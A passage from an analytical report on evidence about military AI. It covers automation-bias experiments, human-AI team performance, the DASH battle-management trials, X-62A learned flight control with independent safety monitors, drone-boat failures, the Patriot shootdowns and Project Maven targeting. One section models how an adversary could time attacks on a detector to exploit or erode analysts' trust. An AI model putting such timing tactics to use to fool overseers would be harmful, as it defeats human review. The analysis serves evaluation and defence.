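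Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures probably exaggerate under-reliance. The AI's advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials with advice, so the 229 rejections counted would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. In most of these cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

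The paper suggests that military education may explain the cadets' lower over-reliance but does not claim to prove it. The members of the public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course credit. Comparing cadets before and after a particular course would give stronger evidence that training reduces over-reliance.

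In a Navy experiment, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel already trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. They worked four sessions while staying awake for more than 24 hours without caffeine. One session, in the morning or early evening, had no circles. The sessions at midnight and the following morning always had them.

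As the operators tired, their detection accuracy with the software stayed stable, but their confidence ratings became worse at distinguishing correct detections from mistakes, and they trusted the software less. The less reliable ratings matter because commanders use them to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. A unit could therefore have the same detection rate at dawn and still send its divers to the wrong places.

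The experiment cannot show that the software protected the operators from fatigue, because no one did the task without it while tired. Trust might have fallen because of repeated false circles rather than lack of sleep, since both increased over the night. Each session contained only five targets of the main type, so one miss changed an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Real searches may contain none, which makes it harder to stay alert.

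### Random advice about a drone strike

The highest rates of misplaced reliance come from a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot, which had warned them that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random.

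When the robot disagreed, the 135 university participants in the first experiment changed their answers 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72 per cent before participants heard the robot to 54 per cent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid and 65 per cent with a plain machine that displayed text.

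These percentages are not comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, which includes trials where the wrong advice matched the cadet's own wrong answer. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could look at the aircraft again, while the drone participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. For the truck detector, this suggests keeping the original video frame in front of the analyst instead of showing only the box and label.

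Participants who changed their answers may have been acting rationally. When two independent judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to follow the one who is right more often. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should follow a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time and ignore one that guesses. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so changing their answers fitted their beliefs. They had little chance to discover their mistake, because the researchers never told them who had been right. The number of disagreements was also a weak clue, because a robot with 90 per cent accuracy would have disagreed with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time in about four of the twelve rounds, and the random robot disagreed in six.

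### Whether the team beats its better member

The Pentagon's planned evaluation harness would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

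Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the first comparison is the weaker test, because a person can improve their score simply by always following a more accurate AI.

The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. The last column below adds a calculation of how often at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right if their errors were independent. This is the best score a team could reach by choosing between their answers.

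| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People seem to have known when to overrule the AI in the bird task, but in the review task they overruled it too often when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust an AI.

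Results also depended on the type of task. Teams showed a performance loss when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as an analyst does with a truck alert. They appeared to gain when creating text or images (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a decision that it does clearly better. Only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to show a benefit.

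Even a good detector may need a reviewer. Individual results varied widely, and a detector that is better on average can still be worse on snow-covered trucks. A reviewer is most valuable when an enemy has found a panel that fools the detector every time, and average accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence about that situation. But a programme that adds a reviewer to a more accurate detector should have to show that the reviewer catches such failures.

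### What the interface remedies achieve

Designers often try to improve reliance by showing how confident the AI is. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, this made no significant difference to team performance. West Point cadets did respond to information about reliability, switching in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. However, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of that description, so a false label in the field could mislead the cadets just as easily.

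An AI system's wording may also affect how much operators trust it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) describes a team exercise in which participants distrusted a software agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported having marked the target.

Explanations can make human–AI teams perform worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that results differed by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

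A likely reason is that explanations make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can raise a system's credibility even when the reasoning behind it is weak. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti as finding that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Feedback lets users learn which explanations to doubt. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, because none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Only 24 of the 370 results combined feedback with explanations.

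Asking operators for their judgement before showing them the machine's answer is meant to keep the answer from influencing them. The aircraft and drone experiments both used this procedure, but the drone participants still deferred to the machine in most disagreements, so it was clearly not enough by itself. It may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first. The procedure also records each disagreement, which a unit could use to send those cases to a second analyst.

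The evidence for training people on a machine's failures is limited but encouraging. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a control task. Practice alone with a flawed system can make people perform worse. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A course for analysts should therefore include known failures and reveal the correct answer each time. Combat seldom provides that feedback, so analysts may only be able to learn to recognise these failures in training.

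Another approach is to slow people down, for example by making them think for a set time before they see the advice or by showing it only when they request it. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. The benefit may not carry over to analysts who have seconds to deal with each alert. The aircraft experiment cannot isolate the effect of the time limit, because its harder rounds also changed the visible features.

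### Attacks on the user's reliance

An enemy may try to exploit these habits. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that a successful attack must both fool the model and get the user to act on the wrong output. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and judged that only nine dealt meaningfully with human factors, though their keyword search may have missed some.

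In this model, a user's trust rises when the AI does well and falls when it makes a visible error. The user accepts the AI's answer when trust is above a threshold and otherwise relies on his own judgement, which an attack on the AI cannot affect. The timing of attacks therefore matters as much as their number.

A simplified version of the model gives the expected number of wrong decisions in ten tasks. The AI normally errs 20 per cent of the time and the user 10 per cent, as in the simulations by Fan and colleagues. The figures below also assume that an attack always causes an error if the user trusts the AI, and that a user who loses trust regains it after three tasks without an attack.

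| Tasks attacked | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| First | 2.5 |
| Last | 2.8 |
| First two | 2.4 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
| First and last | 3.3 |

A second attack immediately after the first achieves nothing, because the user has stopped trusting the AI. Two attacks in a row do slightly less damage than one, because they leave one more task to this user, who makes fewer mistakes than the AI. The second attack works if the enemy waits for trust to recover, so a patient enemy would save his best panel until analysts are used to accepting the detector's alerts.

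A single early attack does less damage than a late one only because this user is more accurate than the AI. If the AI erred 5 per cent of the time and the user 20 per cent, one attack on the first task would cause 1.9 wrong decisions and one on the last task about 1.5. An enemy facing a good detector might therefore do more harm by making it fail visibly, for example by putting out crude decoys that trigger obviously false alerts, so that analysts stop using it.

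These results come from equations and simulations rather than experiments with people, but some older experiments make the second tactic plausible. Smith and colleagues cite work by Dixon and Wickens in which operators of a simulated drone responded less well to alerts after many false alarms. They also cite Madhavan and colleagues, who found that mistakes on easy targets reduced people's trust even when the machine was perfect on hard ones. Researchers could test the timing theory directly by giving two groups of analysts the same number of planted errors, early for one group and late for the other, and comparing how many each group accepts.

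A threat model for the truck detector should therefore include the analyst's expectations. Red teams could test whether a run of decoys makes analysts dismiss real trucks afterwards.

### How far students stand in for crews

In the West Point study, young members of the public followed wrong advice about twice as often as cadets on an identical task, which is the most direct evidence that civilian samples can be misleading. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to team performance across the studies they collected. Civilian experiments are probably fairly reliable for identifying what influences operators, such as low confidence in their own ability, but unreliable for estimating how often a trained crew will make a particular error.

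Cadets also lack the experience of working crews. An operator who has watched a detector work for months may check it less than someone who has just started using it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Most experiments would miss this effect. Berger and colleagues report that the typical study in their collection had one session, no practice and about 30 trials.

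Experimenters also plant errors far more often than a good system would make them. The aircraft advice was wrong half the time, and the targeting recommendations in the 2012 experiment were wrong a fifth of the time. If 1 per cent of a detector's alerts are wrong, an analyst has to judge 2,000 alerts to encounter 20 errors. At ten seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours, too long for an online survey but shorter than a work shift.

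Stress is harder to reproduce. The Navy experiment added real fatigue, but nobody in any of these studies was in danger or could kill anyone by mistake. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, but still describe their task as not particularly stressful and unlike real military procedures. Fear might make a crew hold on to the machine's answer or reject it, and these experiments do not show which is more likely.

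## Field exercises and prototype trials

Military exercises include much of what experiments with operators leave out. A trained crew uses the complete system, often over a real network and for hours at a time. This exposes faults in how the parts work together. For example, a radio link may drop out, two programs may store positions in different formats, or an operator may be too busy to read an alert. But an exercise may allow only a handful of runs. The whole crew usually gets the new equipment at once, which leaves no control group, and the armed service that paid for the exercise decides which results to publish.

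### Machine-made plans in the DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers wrote AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room. Each experiment covered one step of the battle managers' work.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes a trial in which four companies and a team of military programmers built tools to list the possible, permitted and desirable actions for a given object, from attacking it to rescuing it. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario without the tools, then through similar scenarios with them. The average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid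 solutions as people alone, with about the same rate of error.

Everyone did the unaided run first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Practice is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could hide an increase in errors caused by the tools.

The second experiment, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a known target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools from six companies and a military team answered in less than ten seconds. They offered 30 times as many options as people did, with similar accuracy.

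Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters in September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that human staff drew up three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software selected despite cloudy weather. A planner who checks only the range and the type of target would miss that mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks, and expected that people would need to review such plans for the foreseeable future.

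His warning is compatible with the claim of similar accuracy, because thirty times as many options with the same error rate would include thirty times as many faulty ones. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem. The programs also ranked their solutions, so a commander would mainly need to know how often the top few work, which an average over all 300 doesn't measure.

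The Department of War also reports that one change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This is a retrospective estimate that a new trial would need to confirm.

### How much faster

The published gains in speed range from sevenfold to 400-fold, partly because the figures measure different things. The second experiment alone has two official accounts. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports a 16-fold gain according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, while Claude's times imply a far larger one.

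| Experiment | What the figure compares | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Average decision by people with and without tools | 7-fold |
| Second | Recommendations, according to Ohlund | 16-fold |
| Second | One set of plans: 16 minutes against 8 seconds | 120-fold |
| Second | Time per plan: 320 seconds against 0.8 | 400-fold |
| Third | One set of plans: about 19 minutes against less than one | At least 19-fold |

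Only the first row clearly covers the whole decision, including the person's part. That part matters because, as software speeds up planning, checking the plans soon takes longer than producing them. If the software needs eight seconds and the battle manager then spends two minutes checking its plans, the total is 128 seconds and the gain falls from 120-fold to 7.5-fold. Faster software could then save at most another eight seconds.

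### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

In the third experiment, people and software tools produced whole plans, which the Air Force calls courses of action. The problems included an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, again with seven software teams. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the official release, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

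Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, giving them about 20 pages to read beforehand and one hour for problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, because approving new software for the real ones could have taken months. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often an experienced staff fails at familiar work.

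The tools received the same briefing, but the company with the best result had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its program could use. A headquarters at war would need somebody to repeat this work whenever the data changed. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

The 97 per cent is also the highest of several results. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 90 per cent and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would typically be about 97 per cent by chance alone. With 3,000 plans each, chance would raise the highest score by less than one percentage point. The release does not give the number of plans, so readers cannot tell how much of the lead was luck.

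The result doesn't show that developers had fixed the fault Claude described. The simulator could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan to aim an infrared missile through cloud contains no invented fact, so a check for hallucinations could easily miss the error.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, and its account does not mention an independent panel or say whether the raters knew which plans a person had written and which a program had. Nor does it give a success rate for people working with the tools, a comparison the Pentagon later asked for in its evaluation harness. That rate could differ from the tools' own, because a battle manager might repair the faulty 3 per cent or reject good plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output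 as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that people still had work to do on plans that may have counted as valid.

### Linking the steps

In May 2026 a larger experiment, called MASH, connected tools for all three steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' programs. This tested the loose coupling that the SEI's specialists had recommended in 2019. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team's extra week of practice may also have contributed to this improvement.

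The chance of error grows as more steps are linked. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and any error spoils the plan, about 91 per cent of plans will be sound. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out has 13 steps, and generating the plan is only one of them. If all 13 steps had the same 97 per cent accuracy, about 67 per cent of plans would be sound under the same assumptions.

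Reviewers may find such errors harder to spot because they see the finished plan and not the choices behind it. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to prepare the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and ranked the options. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle management programmes, favoured starting with narrow uses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In such uses, operators still know roughly what the answer should look like.

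The operators in MASH acted as evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to find and fix faults quickly, but the same people cannot then judge the result independently. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends matched the previous experiments. A later DASH compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software, and displayed measurements during the trials. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley gives no figures for speed or validity, although the researchers had concluded that a well-designed tool could reduce operators' mental load.

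### Learned control of the X-62A

People have time to object to a bad plan shown on a screen, but not to a bad decision by a program flying a fighter. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified by the Air Force Test Pilot School to test flight-control software. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, software that had learned air combat in simulation flew the aircraft. Engineers put data from each flight back into the simulator for further training (Fortune, 2024). Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said "it's all guesswork" until a program actually flies.

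According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights. The laboratory also reported that, in an earlier campaign, engineers switched control programs on board in minutes and pilots tested two projects within hours of each other.

Rapid software changes help developers but make it harder to gather evidence of safety. Even with unchanged software, 21 flights without a dangerous error would rule out only error rates above about 13 per cent, the same limit as in the scale-model trial of printed decals. If the software changes between flights, the early flights are weaker evidence about the final version.

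The team therefore relied on several safeguards that did not depend on the learned program being right. The Air Current describes the oldest, a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. The system dates from the late 1990s, and its core did not change when the Air Force added the hardware for machine learning. A monitor like this can check speed or height without analysing why the program chose a manoeuvre, so engineers can verify it separately from the program.

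A safety pilot is always on board the X-62A, according to FlightGlobal, and DARPA reported that the two safety pilots in the dogfight trials never had to intervene. The team increased the danger in stages. When the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16, in September 2023, it began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the school's deputy commandant as saying that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed (1,760 feet a second), a safety pilot on a collision course would have had just over a second to notice the danger, take control and turn away. At that distance, the automatic limits and the separation rules matter more than the pilot's reactions.

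The rules that keep pilots safe may make a program less effective in combat. An earlier program beat a human pilot in all five simulated dogfights, but it had not yet learned those rules, according to The Washington Times (2024). Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory revealed who won the real dogfights. The trials are good evidence that a learned program can fly close to another aircraft under tight supervision, but they don't establish that it fights better than a person. The Air Force Test Center reported that later work on the X-62A added another company's program and tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

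DARPA studied trust partly in another aircraft, an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. These signals are hard to interpret, because a racing heart can come from distrust or from a tight turn. Pilots' use of the controls is clearer evidence. The War Zone mentions DARPA tests in which at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. Researchers could measure trust calibration directly by logging when pilots switch the software off and checking whether it was about to make a mistake.

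### One commander and a hundred robots

If one person directs a hundred machines, each machine cannot have its own safety pilot. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to develop swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots for urban combat, and tested swarms at US Army urban training sites. In a 2023 paper on the final exercise, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude that one commander can supervise a swarm of that size.

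A commander of 100 robots has to give orders to groups, such as to surround a building, and let the robots work out their own routes. One person could not steer each robot individually. If each needed ten seconds of attention every ten minutes, the commander would have 1,000 seconds of work in every 600.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combined five components. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. Perhaps people can cope with short bursts of overload, or the threshold was too cautious. Completing a mission is also a coarse measure, because a commander may finish it but miss a warning from one robot. Testers could plant such warnings and count how many the commander notices during the busiest minutes.

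The result came from one team whose commander knew its system well. "One operator" also leaves out the people who set out the robots, change their batteries and collect the broken ones, and any estimate of the personnel an army would save has to include them.

### From six months to days

A swarm or a fleet also needs new software whenever the enemy changes its equipment. The US Navy uses underwater drones to scan the sea floor with sonar, and an onboard model picks out objects that look like mines. A new type of mine, or a sea floor with different rocks, can make the model unreliable. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit set up Project AMMO to speed up retraining with commercial software for building, deploying and monitoring models. The time needed for an update reportedly fell from about six months to days.

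For a ship waiting to pass through a minefield, that could determine whether it gets a useful update at all. But the time per update doesn't show whether the new model finds more mines. A model that learns a new type of mine may become worse at recognising an old one, so every update needs a test on the older types as well.

Frequent updates also create more chances for a fault to get through. If an update takes five days, the Navy could release 36 in the six months it once needed for one. Assuming each update has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in six months rises from 2 to 52 per cent. The fleet could also correct the fault within days, provided somebody noticed it. Missed mines, like missed trucks, trigger no alert, so the Navy would need to send some drones over practice mines in known positions to check that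 they detect them.

### When the drone boats stopped

Failed trials seldom appear in official releases. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a US Navy test off California that May, in which about 30 drone boats used software from the defence company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and stopped in the water, endangering other vessels.

Machines are often designed to stop, as a safety measure, when they receive instructions they can't use. This works for a warehouse robot, but a stationary boat can drift into another vessel's path, and in a battle it is an easy target. Reuters reported that in a separate test that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Safe-mode requirements therefore have to specify what is safe in each setting. For a boat, that might mean holding a slow course away from the others or handing control to a person within a set number of seconds.

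Trials with one boat at a time, however often testers repeat them, can miss failures that stop many boats at once. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping in a test, ten or more would stop together in about one test in a million. When many do stop together, the likely cause is something they share, such as a software version or a faulty message.

Anduril replied that the purpose of testing is to find failures. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a prototype to work the first time, and a service that punished every failure would encourage companies to arrange easy tests. But the argument holds only if the company identifies the cause, corrects it and repeats the test under the same conditions with the same number of boats, and if the Navy waits for that result before relying on the fleet.

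## Combat use and accident investigations

A failure that developers could repair after a trial may kill people in combat, and the public often learns the cause only if an official inquiry publishes it. Some of the most detailed inquiries concern the Patriot, an automated US Army air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its record is a good guide to how a crew behaves when it has about a minute to overrule a machine. Because engineers wrote Patriot's rules for classifying objects instead of training it on data, the record offers no guidance on poisoned training data or adversarial patches.

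### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's reconstruction of the accident, which happened as the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003.

1. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft.
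2. The battery sent an encrypted radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because a power supply had failed without a warning in the cockpit.
3. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
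4. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Repairing the transponder would have left the broad classification criteria unchanged, so another aircraft with a silent transponder could still have been misidentified.

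The second shootdown followed an attempt to make the system safer. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could check a target before firing. In April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

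Central Command instead found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If Hawley is right, better aircraft recognition would not have prevented the launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, warned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

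The causes fall under all three demands, although no enemy deception was involved.

| Demand | Causes in the two shootdowns |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Broad classification criteria, a transponder that failed silently, a false track from interference |
| Scalability | Missing data links and codes, return routes planned without regard to Patriot's positions, very heavy friendly air traffic |
| Human factors | Training to trust the system, about a minute to decide, an order that meant "prepare" but caused a launch |

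The traffic matters because of the base-rate effect described earlier for the truck detector. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005 per cent, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units. The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

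Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and information about it did not reach the operators' training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skills at following other air traffic.

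The case for automation was also strong. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission. He thinks this took Patriot out of combat, because permission would often have come too late. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

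### How Project Maven became a targeting system

The Pentagon began Project Maven because it had more drone video than anyone had time to watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to process it. According to Lawfare, one of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model could mark a certain object with a white dot wherever it appeared on the screen. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project in April 2017. The team fielded its first algorithms by the end of that year.

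Google was an early partner but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). The data company Palantir took over as the main industrial partner.

A raid in Syria in 2019 illustrates the difference between detecting an object and identifying a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed near the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of vehicle detection would have counted this as a success.

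The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software platform for the programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a box, compare, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models (Anthropic's Claude until 2026) let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

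The model used for this work may change. The Pentagon barred its suppliers from using Claude in their Pentagon work because of a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's productivity is that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

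The corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to fit the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they could ask the developers to improve it. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one interim exercise. The team did not attribute quotations, in order to protect its sources.

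She set out to explain how the military built the system, not to measure it. Her study does not define the "performance" that the two cells had in common, list who counted towards the 2,000, or report how many targets either cell got wrong. The comparison is also between exercises and a war. On a practice range, the organisers know where the targets are and no civilians live among them, so a cell may need fewer people to check its work.

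Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, later described a smaller reduction in staff. According to Hvylya, which relays an investigation by The Economist, he said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. Both figures may be right, because planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs. But a commander who cut his staff by 99 per cent based on the first figure would take a large risk.

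Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview quoted by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this means the labour per target fell by a factor of at least 1,300. Working 12 hours every day, that person would have had five minutes for each target.

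### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) both report that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on how many of these came from Maven. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, while Military Times mentions "hundreds" of strike coordinates.

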